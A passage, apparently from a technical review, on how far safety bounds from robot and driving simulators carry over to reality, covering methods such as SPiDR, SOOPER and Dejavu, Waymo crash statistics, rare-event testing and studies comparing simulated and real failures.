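With little data, the fitted spread can be misleading. Suppose the robot drifts sideways by an unknown constant amount per step, with random noise of 1 mm, and the engineer records 20 steps. The best-fitting spread is the observed variance minus the noise variance, or zero if that is negative. It is exactly zero in about 60% of such data sets, so domain randomisation then produces only one simulator. That simulator's drift is typically wrong by 0.22 mm per step, which adds up to 6.7 cm over 300 steps if nothing corrects it, more than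 the robot's 6 cm margin. The spread describes how much the parameters seem to vary between steps, not how uncertain the engineer should be about them. A confidence region like the one in the linear case avoids this mistake.

### Penalising disagreement among simulators

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses safety directly. Each step has a cost, such as 1 for touching an obstacle, and the expected total cost must stay within a budget d. Later costs count less, by a factor γ per step, as in the simulation lemma.

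They first show that averaging can produce a policy that exceeds the budget even if every simulator is close to reality. In their example, a policy chooses between two actions. With a mismatch of 0.05, the more rewarding action leads to a costly state with probability 55% in every simulator, which is exactly the permitted level, so domain randomisation selects it. In reality the probability is 60%. The other action would have been safe, with a real probability of 55%. The example works for any mismatch up to 0.25 because a policy that maximises reward uses the whole budget and leaves no margin for error.

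To add a margin, As and colleagues use a Wasserstein version of the simulation lemma:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average distance between simulated and real next states

L is a Lipschitz constant for the expected future cost. Suppose γ = 0.99, every simulated step is wrong by 1 mm, and moving the robot by 1 cm changes its expected future cost by at most 0.1, so L is 10 per metre. The last term is then 99 × 10 × 0.001, or about 1. A policy that keeps the whole right-hand side within the budget is safe in reality.

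Nobody knows how far the simulator is from reality at each state, so SPiDR instead uses how much the predictions of different simulators vary. At each training step, it predicts the next state with several simulators that have different parameters, adds up the variances of their predictions, multiplies the sum by a constant λ, and adds the result to the cost. The policy learns to avoid situations where the predictions differ.

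The safety theorem holds if the future cost has a Lipschitz constant and the penalty, which is λ times the variance across simulators, is at least as large as the term it replaces. As and colleagues show that a suitable λ exists when the real dynamics are close enough to the average of the randomised simulators, but an engineer cannot check this without real data. If every simulator leaves out wheel slip, their predictions may match on exactly the turns where the real robot slides. The variance also scales with the square of the distance between predictions, while the required penalty scales with the distance itself. If noise is negligible, a λ that gives the right penalty where the simulators differ by 1 cm gives a tenth of the required penalty where they differ by 1 mm.

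In hardware tests, As and colleagues ran their policies five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a Unitree Go1 quadruped. SPiDR kept the measured cost within the budget on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because its slower policy did not overshoot the target. On the quadruped, SPiDR completed every trial without falling, while RAMU, another method for robust safe training, succeeded in only 12% of trials with its default settings. These results are good evidence that the penalty helps, but ten trials are again too few to guarantee a success rate above 74%.

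### Learning on the real robot with a fallback

A policy trained in simulation can also serve as a safe fallback while the robot learns from real runs. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SOOPER. The engineer first trains a cautious policy that keeps the total safety cost within a budget under every dynamics model within a known error bound of the simulator. The real robot then learns a second policy to improve on the cautious one. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes that action and then returns to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

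Suppose the budget is 5 and the robot has accumulated a cost of 3. The new policy may act if the pessimistic estimate of future cost is 1.5, but the robot falls back if it is 2.5. Each run improves the model of the real dynamics, which lowers these estimates and lets the new policy act more often. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. They also prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy tends to zero.

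The proof needs a valid bound on the simulator's one-step error, which was hard to certify with the Lipschitz methods. It also assumes normally distributed noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known limit on the complexity of the dynamics, and a model whose stated uncertainty range contains the true dynamics everywhere.

The proof's constants are also very conservative. With three state variables, γ = 0.99, noise of 0.01 and the remaining factors set to 1, the formula multiplies the model's uncertainty by about 27,000. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add 27 to the cost of a step, although no real step can cost more than 1. The experiments estimate uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. This worked well, but nothing guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the ensemble's estimated uncertainty.

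Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real race car with delays in its motors and position measurements. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, learning roughly doubled the reward of the policy from simulation, and the reported cost stayed within the budget throughout.

### Judging a new policy from an old policy's runs

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) make a safety argument that doesn't depend on the simulator. Their method, Dejavu, requires a baseline policy that already operates safely in the real world. An engineer can train a candidate policy in a simulator of any quality. Dejavu then uses the baseline's real runs to estimate the candidate's real cost before the candidate acts in the real world, whereas a paired test would have to run the candidate there.

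This is possible because the baseline chooses its actions partly at random. Suppose the wheeled robot's baseline takes a narrow passage slowly with probability 80% and fast with probability 20%. It collides with a box in 1% of slow passes and 6% of fast ones. In 1,000 baseline runs, we expect 8 collisions at low speed and 12 at high speed. The candidate would choose each speed half the time, so it would make slow passes 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as often as the baseline and fast ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as often. Reweighting the collisions gives 8 × 0.625 + 12 × 2.5 = 35 per 1,000 runs, so the candidate's collision rate would be 3.5%.

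For a run with many decisions, the weight at step t is the product of the ratios so far:

ρ_t = product over steps i ≤ t of (candidate's probability of action a_i)/(baseline's probability of action a_i)

The real world's transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the engineer does not need to know them. The sum of the weighted, discounted costs, averaged over baseline runs, equals the candidate's expected cost in reality. This technique is called importance sampling.

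### A bound that allows stopping at any time

The next step is to turn the average of finitely many weighted costs into an upper bound. Dejavu uses the same kind of imaginary betting as SureSim's intervals. Let Y_n be the weighted cost of run n, divided by its largest possible value so that it lies between 0 and 1. To test whether the true mean could be m, start with a capital of 1 and update it after each run:

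new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(m − Y_n))

The stake λ may depend only on earlier runs and may never risk more than the whole capital. If the true mean is m, then the bets are fair and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If it does reach 1/α, the engineer can reject m and every larger value. Because the probability limit holds however many runs are made, the engineer can check after each batch and stop as soon as the upper bound falls below the cost limit. The worst-of-N formula, by contrast, requires a number of runs fixed in advance.

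Dejavu also limits the risk over all future updates. Tangri and Calliess allow a total probability of 7.5% that any test ever approves an unsafe policy. A simple way to split this total is to give successive tests 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of it, since these fractions add up to 1. The tenth test would then have an allowance of only 0.07%, and would need far more data than the first. When a test approves a candidate, Dejavu therefore passes that test's allowance on to the next one. This keeps the total within 7.5% because every approval before the first unsafe one was correct, and so did not use up its allowance. With another 2.5% for the chance that the first baseline was unsafe, the probability that any deployed policy ever exceeds the cost limit is at most 10%.

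The candidate must not depend on the data used to test it. After a rejection, however, the baseline runs can be reused to test the next candidate.

### Clipping the weights

The betting bound requires a known maximum weight, but each weight is a product of many ratios and can become very large. Dejavu assumes that the weights never exceed a chosen limit, about 2.7 in the experiments, and replaces any larger weight with that limit. This clipping can only make the candidate look better than it is, so any error it introduces is in the unsafe direction.

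The assumption cannot hold exactly for many common policies. If the candidate and the baseline both add normally distributed noise of the same size to their commands but have different means, the ratio has no upper limit. If the candidate shifts the average command by 4.5% of that noise's standard deviation at every step, and the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal, clipping removes 0.3% of the average weight at step 100 and 29% at step 1,000. A candidate therefore has to stay close to the baseline, and Dejavu's training penalises it for moving away.

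Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks. The agent had to run without exceeding 3.21 m/s in HalfCheetahVelocity, reach a goal without entering hazards in PointGoal, and cross a small grid while avoiding icy tiles in IcyLake. Each violation incurred a penalty of 1 per step. They report the average share of the weight left after clipping, which would be 1 if their assumption held.

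| Benchmark | Cost limit | Average share of weight kept | Average "real" steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 5 | 0.80 | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal | 8 | 0.92 | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.80 million |

By this measure, the assumption failed in all three, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiments. If clipping removed 20% of the cost in HalfCheetahVelocity, a candidate with a true cost of 6 would have an estimated cost of 4.8 and appear to meet the limit of 5. Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on this bias, and an engineer could add that bound to the estimated cost. But if clipping removed the same share at every step, the bound would be 20 for HalfCheetahVelocity, four times the limit.

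The test needs many runs, which may have prevented harm. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a run's weighted cost can in principle reach 272, so the betting bound falls slowly. Even a candidate that never incurred a cost would need at least 427 runs to pass the first test. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, a candidate with an average weighted cost of 4 would need at least 2,100 runs on average, but one test can add at most 1,024. Candidates that pass are therefore likely to have an apparent cost well below 5, which leaves room for some bias.

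IcyLake has another discrepancy. The theorem adds the largest cost that could arise after the recorded steps, which is 36.6 for 100 steps and γ = 0.99, so no candidate could meet the limit of 1.4. The experiments presumably counted any cost after an episode ended as zero.

### What the benchmarks found

In each benchmark, the "real" system was also a simulation, with stronger motors and different masses and damping or, in IcyLake, a lower probability that a move would succeed. Tangri and Calliess report that Dejavu kept to its lifetime guarantee in all three benchmarks over 20 repetitions. Even with no violation in 20 repetitions, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation would be 14%, so the experiments cannot confirm that this probability is within the promised 10%.

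Dejavu also collected more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. One of these, high-confidence policy improvement, is an earlier method that also tests candidates on reweighted runs but proposes them from real data. It hardly changed its policy. The other, SPiDR, used no "real" data to train its policies, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty by testing several values, each on three "real" environments, which an engineer preparing a first deployment could not do. A fourth method, constrained policy optimisation, learned directly on the "real" side. It collected the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

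### What Dejavu needs instead of a good simulator

Tangri and Calliess correctly say that, under their theorem, simulation quality affects only the amount of real data needed, not the safety guarantee. A poor simulator produces unsafe candidates, which the test rejects, or candidates so close to the limit that they need too many runs to pass.

At a tenth of a second per step, collecting 9.57 million steps of real data would take the wheeled robot 11 days of continuous driving. This is more acceptable if the baseline is already doing useful work, as in a warehouse or a fleet of delivery robots, because collecting the data then takes little extra time.

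The baseline also has to choose its actions at random, with some chance of taking any action that the candidate might take. If the wheeled robot's baseline never drives fast through a narrow passage, its runs contain no information about what happens when the robot does, and reweighting them can't add any. Many deployed controllers always choose the same action in the same situation. Adding randomness to them means occasionally taking actions that the engineer considers worse, some of which may be dangerous.

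The guarantee also assumes independent runs under unchanging conditions. If the floor becomes dusty after the baseline runs, the reweighted costs still describe the candidate on the clean floor. The guarantee applies to an average discounted cost, not the probability of an accident. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts about 5% as much as one at the start.

Finally, Dejavu cannot approve the first policy run in the real world, because there are no earlier runs to reweight. Tangri and Calliess accept an initial policy that is safe by construction, or one that passes the betting test on its own real runs. In HalfCheetahVelocity and PointGoal, that check took 256 "real" runs. An engineer deciding whether to allow those runs on a physical robot still depends on the simulator.

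## Can a transferred bound cover rare failures?

A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for a wheeled robot among boxes, but a car on public roads has to fail far less often. Traffic crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). A guarantee from simulation would have to bound rates that low to cover fatal crashes.

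### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety by road testing alone. It uses the worst-of-N formula, treating every mile as a test. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is at most the 2013 figure of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109)). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

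Those miles would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody died. Suppose the cars' true rate λ is 20% below the human rate H, and the test should have an 80% chance of detecting this at 95% confidence. The number of miles n is then

n = λ × ( (1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ) )²

which gives 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the figure is 161 million miles.

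*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the 275 million, which comes from an exact formula, and it hardly matters for a 20% improvement, where the test would include about 100 deaths. But it matters for large improvements. If the cars were 80% safer than people, the approximate formula would give 177 million miles, less than the minimum for a perfect record, while an exact calculation gives about 580 million.

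### What 271 million driverless miles have settled

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities, whoever was at fault. The published rates and differences imply these counts:

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
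|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Even with only three crashes, the 95% interval ends at 8.8, which is 15% of 58, so sampling error cannot explain the difference in any row. A systematic error in the human benchmark could, but it would have to be very large. The method comes from a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached similar results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used each crash report to judge whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. Over about 50 million miles, it found 68% fewer crashes that met this standard and 81% fewer injury crashes.

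Waymo's record does not yet show a death rate below the 2025 national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 272 million miles without a death, and Waymo has driven almost exactly that far with at least one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car. Even if this was the only death, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 1.75 per 100 million miles. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads and counts each death once even if several vehicles were involved. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles.

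The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the number of miles. Impact NYC claimed in a report that Waymo has a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, which Miller (2026) rejects. Waymo says that no public data source gives both crashes and mileage for taxis across a wide range of outcomes.

The figures also pool many software releases. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who cautions that the technology may have changed since many of the miles were driven. At the fleet's recent pace of about 17 million miles a month, a single release would need 16 months to cover 272 million miles. If it had no serious crashes, less than a month would be enough to show that its rate of such crashes was below the human one. In both cases, the evidence would come from miles driven with passengers after the release.

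The crash rates also exclude freeways. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure. The company had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing, so these events would not appear in the table even if it included freeways.

Real data are thus enough to establish the rates of injury and airbag crashes for Waymo's pooled releases on surface streets in its main cities, without a simulator. Few other companies publish the data needed to do even this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crash rates have been studied only for operators that publish their mileage. Baidu's Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles in China, but Understanding AI found no public crash data for those miles. Engineers still need other evidence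 for death rates, new places and releases that have not yet been driven.

Earlier evidence can reduce the miles required. A 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that Kalra and Paddock assume no prior knowledge of the car, although developers take abundant precautions before they let it drive. Suppose the death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice it. An engineer who initially gives the low rate a 90% chance will be 98.6% sure of it after 100 million miles without a death, compared with only 89% for one who starts at 50%. The post adds that strong claims are still hard to prove. If the initial 90% comes from a simulator, it depends on a bound on the simulator's error.

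### The floor under an additive bound

Several of the bounds in the earlier sections have the form

p_real ≤ p_sim + δ

For conformance, δ is the share of pairs in which the real run differs too much from the simulated one. For total variation, it is the shift radius. Since p_sim cannot be negative, the bound never falls below δ, even if the simulated car never crashes. To claim a failure rate of one in a million, the engineer must show that δ is at most one in a million.

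If the trajectory gap never exceeds its limit in about 3/δ paired runs, then by the worst-of-N formula, the probability that it does so is at most δ, with 95% confidence. But every pair includes a real run, and 3/δ real runs without a failure would directly establish a failure rate of at most δ with the same confidence. Estimating the distance between two score distributions takes far more runs, as the example with 100 real runs showed, because the number required by the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality is proportional to 1/δ².

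| Failure rate to prove | Real runs, tested directly | Pairs within the gap limit | Real runs to bound the score distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 1.5 trillion |

At 30 seconds per run, the wheeled robot takes 25 hours to complete 2,995 runs and almost three years to complete 3 million. The third column is also optimistic because it assumes no failures in simulation. If the simulated failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a claim of 1 in 1,000 leaves only 9 in 10,000 for δ and takes 3,328 pairs.

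A cleverer analysis of the same data cannot remove the floor. Two buildings could be identical except that, in the second, the robot meets a wet patch in one run out of 10,000 and always crashes there. The simulator contains no wet patches. In 299 paired runs, the robot has a 97% chance of meeting none, so the engineer will almost always see the same data in both buildings. More simulation does not help, because the simulator is the same for both. The correction from paired tests has the same limitation, since it is zero when there is no failure in either half of any pair. Luo and colleagues note that measuring the tails is critical for validation but outside the focus of their work.

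Going below the floor takes an assumption that rules out the second building, or real tests aimed at the wet patch.

### Multiplying instead of adding

One such assumption limits the ratio of real to simulated probabilities. If no kind of run is more than M times as likely in reality as in simulation, then summing over all the runs that fail gives

p_real ≤ M × p_sim

A small simulated failure rate now implies a small real one. With M = 10, a simulated rate of one in ten million supports a real rate of one in a million, and showing that the simulated rate is that low takes about 30 million simulated runs.

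The narrow passages occur in 2% of simulated runs and 30% of real ones, so M is 15. The χ² divergence, which is half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the simulated runs, is 2.0. The table gives the resulting bounds on the real failure rate for the original policy, which fails in 0.2% of simulated runs, and for a much better policy.

| Assumption about the shift | Simulated rate 0.2% | Simulated rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
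|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.28 | 28.2% | 28% |
| χ² divergence at most 2.0 | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| Ratio at most 15 | 3.0% | 0.0015% |

The original policy's real failure rate is 1.6%. The χ² divergence lies between the other two because it limits the average square of the ratio of real to simulated probability instead of the ratio's maximum, so the real failure rate can grow with the square root of the simulated rate. To use it to claim a real rate of at most one in a million, the simulated rate would have to be about 1 in 4 trillion.

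Like the χ² divergence, the ratio bound requires the simulator to include everything that can happen in reality. Ratios also multiply over time. If each of the wheeled robot's 300 steps has a ratio of at most 1.01, M is about 20 for the whole run, but at 1.05 per step it is more than 2 million. The assumption therefore suits conditions fixed once per run, such as the layout or the lighting, better than noise that changes at every step.

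Making the simulator more variable than reality helps keep the ratio finite. Suppose a distance sensor has a constant error in each run, and across real runs this error is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the simulator uses a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, the ratio never exceeds 1.66. If the simulator's standard deviation were also 1 cm, the ratio would have no upper limit. This calculation assumes that the real errors are normally distributed far beyond the largest one measured.

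### Why the tail hides a bad ratio

Suppose a driverless car follows another car and crashes only if that car brakes harder than 8 m/s². The simulator draws the braking from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the probability of a crash is one in a billion. Real braking follows the same distribution in 99% of encounters. In the other 1%, perhaps because the driver is distracted, the standard deviation is 3.

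In 1,000 encounters, the car ahead brakes harder than 4 m/s² an average of 23 times in the simulator and 25 times in reality. The real rate is 1.1 times the simulated rate, a difference too small to detect from 1,000 observations. Above 8 m/s², the real rate is about 230,000 times the simulated rate. The real crash rate is one in 4,400 encounters, and there is an 80% chance that 1,000 real encounters would include no braking this hard.

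The additive bound from total variation is valid in this example but too loose to be useful. The two distributions differ by at most 0.01, so the bound allows a crash rate as high as 1%. The ratio bound would be useful if the engineer knew M, but an M of 10 inferred from ordinary braking would be wrong by a factor of 23,000.

Measuring the ratio of real to simulated probability for a rare failure doesn't reduce the number of real tests needed. To show that a failure with simulated probability p is at most M times as likely in reality, the engineer must show that its real probability is at most Mp. This takes about 3/(Mp) real runs if the failure never occurs in them. Since Mp is the failure rate the engineer wants to prove, the same runs could have tested for failure directly. A ratio bound saves real tests only if it comes from knowledge of how the rare failures arise.

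### Physical limits, known frequencies and reuse

Physics sometimes gives a bound with no δ. If a car's brakes always deliver at least 5 m/s² and respond within 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s stops within 2 + 10 = 12 metres, so it cannot hit a stationary obstacle that it detects farther away than that. An incrementally stable controller or a correct Lipschitz constant can similarly keep the whole real trajectory within a fixed distance of the simulated one. Three million simulated runs that all stay farther than this distance from failure would then support a real failure rate of at most one in a million. But the bound holds only while its assumptions do, and ice or a worn brake line can break them. Showing that this happens less than once in a million runs is as hard as before, unless inspection or engineering data can establish it.

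Knowing how often a dangerous condition occurs can also reduce the number of real tests needed. In the second building, the robot meets a wet patch in one run out of 10,000. The engineer can wet the floor deliberately and make 299 real runs across it. If none fails, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of such runs fail, so wet patches add at most one in a million to the overall failure rate. Collecting 299 runs with naturally occurring wet patches would take about 3 million runs. This method requires the engineer to know that wet patches exist and to have records of how common they are. The failure rate on the other 99.99% of runs still has to be bounded separately.

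Reusing a bound does not reduce the number of real runs needed to establish it, but it lets several controllers share those runs. If a δ of one in a million describes only the surroundings, not the controller, 3 million real runs can serve ten successive controllers, while testing each controller directly would take 30 million. Traffic is less suited to this than dust or lighting, because other drivers react to the car. Of 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, 48 involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind, and a software release that brakes differently may change how often that happens.

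### Making crashes common in the simulator

Plain simulation is slow to find rare crashes. To estimate the one-in-a-billion crash rate with a standard error of 10%, an engineer would need about 100 billion simulated encounters. Importance sampling, which Dejavu applies to real runs, can also make dangerous cases more common in a simulator. It draws each encounter x from a new distribution q instead of the simulator's own distribution p, and calculates

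estimate = average over runs of (1 if x is a crash, otherwise 0) × p(x)/q(x)

If q centres the other car's braking on 8 m/s² instead of 2, about half of the encounters end in crashes, and each crash gets a tiny weight. The same precision then takes about 690 runs. But if q makes one kind of crash common and almost never produces another, the estimate will usually be too low and still look precise.

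The 690 runs correctly estimate the simulator's failure rate at one in a billion, but the real rate in the example is one in 4,400. Importance sampling cannot reveal this difference because it reduces the sampling error and leaves the model error unchanged. Dejavu's reweighting of real runs is safer in this respect because the engineer wrote both policies and knows the ratio between them, whereas nobody knows the ratio between simulated and real traffic.

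In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied these methods to complete driving systems. Their algorithm adjusted q step by step towards dangerous traffic in a highway scenario, and estimated the crash probability 2 to 20 times faster than plain simulation. They also reported a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing, but that comparison treats a simulated mile as equal to a real one, which is the assumption in question. Their estimate depends on their model of normal traffic, and the experiment did not test how well that model predicts real crashes.

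Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, went further by using a real car. They trained simulated background vehicles to make hostile manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash, and weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. The real car then drove on a highway track and an urban track while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. They reported that this method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than evaluating the car under ordinary driving conditions.

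This removes part of the model error as well as sampling error. The tyres, brakes and delays are real, and the dangerous encounters happen often enough to test them, as with the deliberately wet floor. But the other vehicles exist only in the computer, so the tests do not show whether cameras and lidar would have detected them. The weights also depend on a model of how often human drivers make each manoeuvre. If that model used the normal distribution from the braking example, the estimated crash rate would still be far too low, even with a perfect test car and millions of track encounters.

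Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This method needs no traffic model to generate the situations, because they come from real crashes, but the simulator still has to predict how the car would have moved and how everyone else would have reacted.

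Records of human crashes also leave out failures that human drivers rarely cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp, and a little over two minutes later two other vehicles collided beside it. One of them, a pickup truck, broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

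## How are simulators checked against reality in practice, and what did the checks find?

A transferred bound predicts how often the real system will fail, so new real tests can contradict it. By the conformance argument, the wheeled robot should have at least 2 cm to spare in 94% of real runs. To check this, the engineer makes further real runs, not used in the calibration, on layouts from the same mix and counts how many have less than 2 cm to spare.

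### How many tests would check a bound

Suppose the engineer makes 50 new runs. If 6% of all real runs fall short, the most the bound allows, the sample will contain three such runs on average, and seven or more only 3% of the time. Seven or more would be good evidence against the bound. But if the true share were 12%, twice the limit, the sample would still have a 61% chance of containing fewer than seven. To detect such a doubling with 80% probability, the engineer would need about 140 runs.

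This tests the failure rate but not the confidence. To test a stated confidence of 95%, the engineer has to repeat the calibration on fresh data and count how often the bound is too optimistic, which should happen at most about 5 times in 100. With 59 pairs per calibration, 100 calibrations need 5,900 real runs, plus the runs that check each bound. An engineer with 1,000 real runs can draw random batches from them instead, but the batches overlap, so the result is approximate.

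Badithela and colleagues checked coverage only on artificial scores, and Akella and colleagues tested a single calibration for each robot, with 40 runs on the Robotarium and 10 on a quadruped. In the clearest coverage check against reality so far, which used spacecraft images, error regions calibrated on synthetic images were too small for real ones.

Such checks are rare in driving research too. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) classified 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap. Of these, 132 compare matched simulated and real data, but only 34 report a safety outcome such as a collision rate, and only 8 report a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Their seven categories of metric do not include coverage. In their terms, a simulator creates false confidence when it fails to expose real failures, and false alarms when it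 reports failures that do not happen in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time but cannot invalidate a guarantee, whereas false confidence can.

### Correlation and ranking

Researchers who study robot policies usually check whether the policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. The common measure is the Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line when one rate is plotted against the other.

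Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). A policy's violation is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there is none. The MMRV is the average violation across policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 65% and 30% of real runs, and the simulator swaps the first two. Those two have violations of 0.05 each, the third has a violation of zero, and the MMRV is 0.033. If it swapped the first and last instead, the MMRV would be 0.38.

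Neither measure quantifies the gap between simulated and real success rates. If four policies succeed in 99%, 98%, 97% and 96% of simulated runs and in 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of real ones, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. An engineer could choose the best policy correctly and still underestimate its failure rate by a factor of 20. Li and colleagues say that they aim to predict relative performance. MMRV is also low whenever the policies have similar real success rates. If those rates all lie within three percentage points of one another, even a simulator that ranks the policies at random has an MMRV of at most 0.03.

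### Which failures recurred on real vehicles

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a full-size car. The car, running Baidu's Apollo driving software, turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. Of 1,294 simulated tests with random timings, 2% violated it. The researchers chose two unsafe tests, three marginally safe ones and two clearly safe ones, and repeated them on a test track with a pedestrian dummy, for a total of 23 runs.

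The two tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one collision. The safe and marginal tests stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs. The exception was a marginal test in which the car kept 5.85 m away in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track.

That one run matters more to a guarantee than the five recurrences, because 98% of the simulated tests were safe. If the 15 runs were a random sample of safe tests, the estimated real failure rate would be

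0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15 = 7.8%

or about four times the simulated rate, and the one near miss would account for most of it. The estimate is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs repeated marginal tests. An engineer who wants to transfer a failure rate has to spend most of the track time on randomly chosen tests that the simulator passed. Fremont and colleagues were looking for failures, which calls for the opposite choice. Their setup took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

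Fremont and colleagues also measured the distance between real and simulated trajectories. For four track runs, they simulated the test again with the timings recorded on the track. The average Skorokhod distance between the real and simulated paths was 5 to 11, counting metres and seconds together. The largest simulated margin in any of the seven tests was 3.45 m, less than these averages, so conformance could not have certified even the safest test. They conclude that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car from simulation alone. The track runs themselves varied widely, partly because a person triggered the dummy by hand. In five runs of one test, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m.

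A smaller vehicle allows many more comparisons. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) tested three lane-keeping networks on a 1:16-scale car and in a simulated copy of its track, with camera images degraded by blur, noise, weather effects or changed brightness. In 58% of 285 tests, the networks either failed equally severely in simulation and on the real track or did not fail in either. The failure was worse on the real track in 27% of tests and worse in simulation in 15%. Of 86 tests that the networks passed in simulation, they failed 25 (29%) on the real track.

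The networks' steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and in reality, but the cars' positions on the track differed. Comparing only the commands would have missed this difference, which probably came from delays and mechanical response as well as from the images.

Stocco and colleagues then asked whether simulation could identify which passed tests might fail in reality. They measured how uncertain each network was in simulation and selected for the real track the half of the passed tests where the network was more uncertain. This would have found 21 of the 25 failures with 42 real tests. But 4 of the 44 tests left out failed in reality, and that 9% failure rate is too high to treat those tests as passed.

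A simulator can also be too pessimistic in some respects and too optimistic in others. When Stocco and colleagues deliberately altered images to mislead the networks, the networks did worse in simulation than in reality on 16 of 36 tests, and worse in reality on none. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to drive forwards. The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of the real peak roll. A limit on sideways acceleration verified in this simulator would have held comfortably in the real runs, but a limit on roll could have been greatly exceeded. To avoid accidents, the researchers ran real trials only where the simulator predicted that the car would stay well away from its dynamic limits, but those predictions are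 unreliable if the simulator understates roll about tenfold.

### Simulators tuned to the policies they test

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation policies in a room with cardboard obstacles and in a 3D scan of the same room. They made 810 runs, half of them on a real robot over 40 hours. With the simulator settings of a public competition, nearly every policy almost always succeeded in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18.

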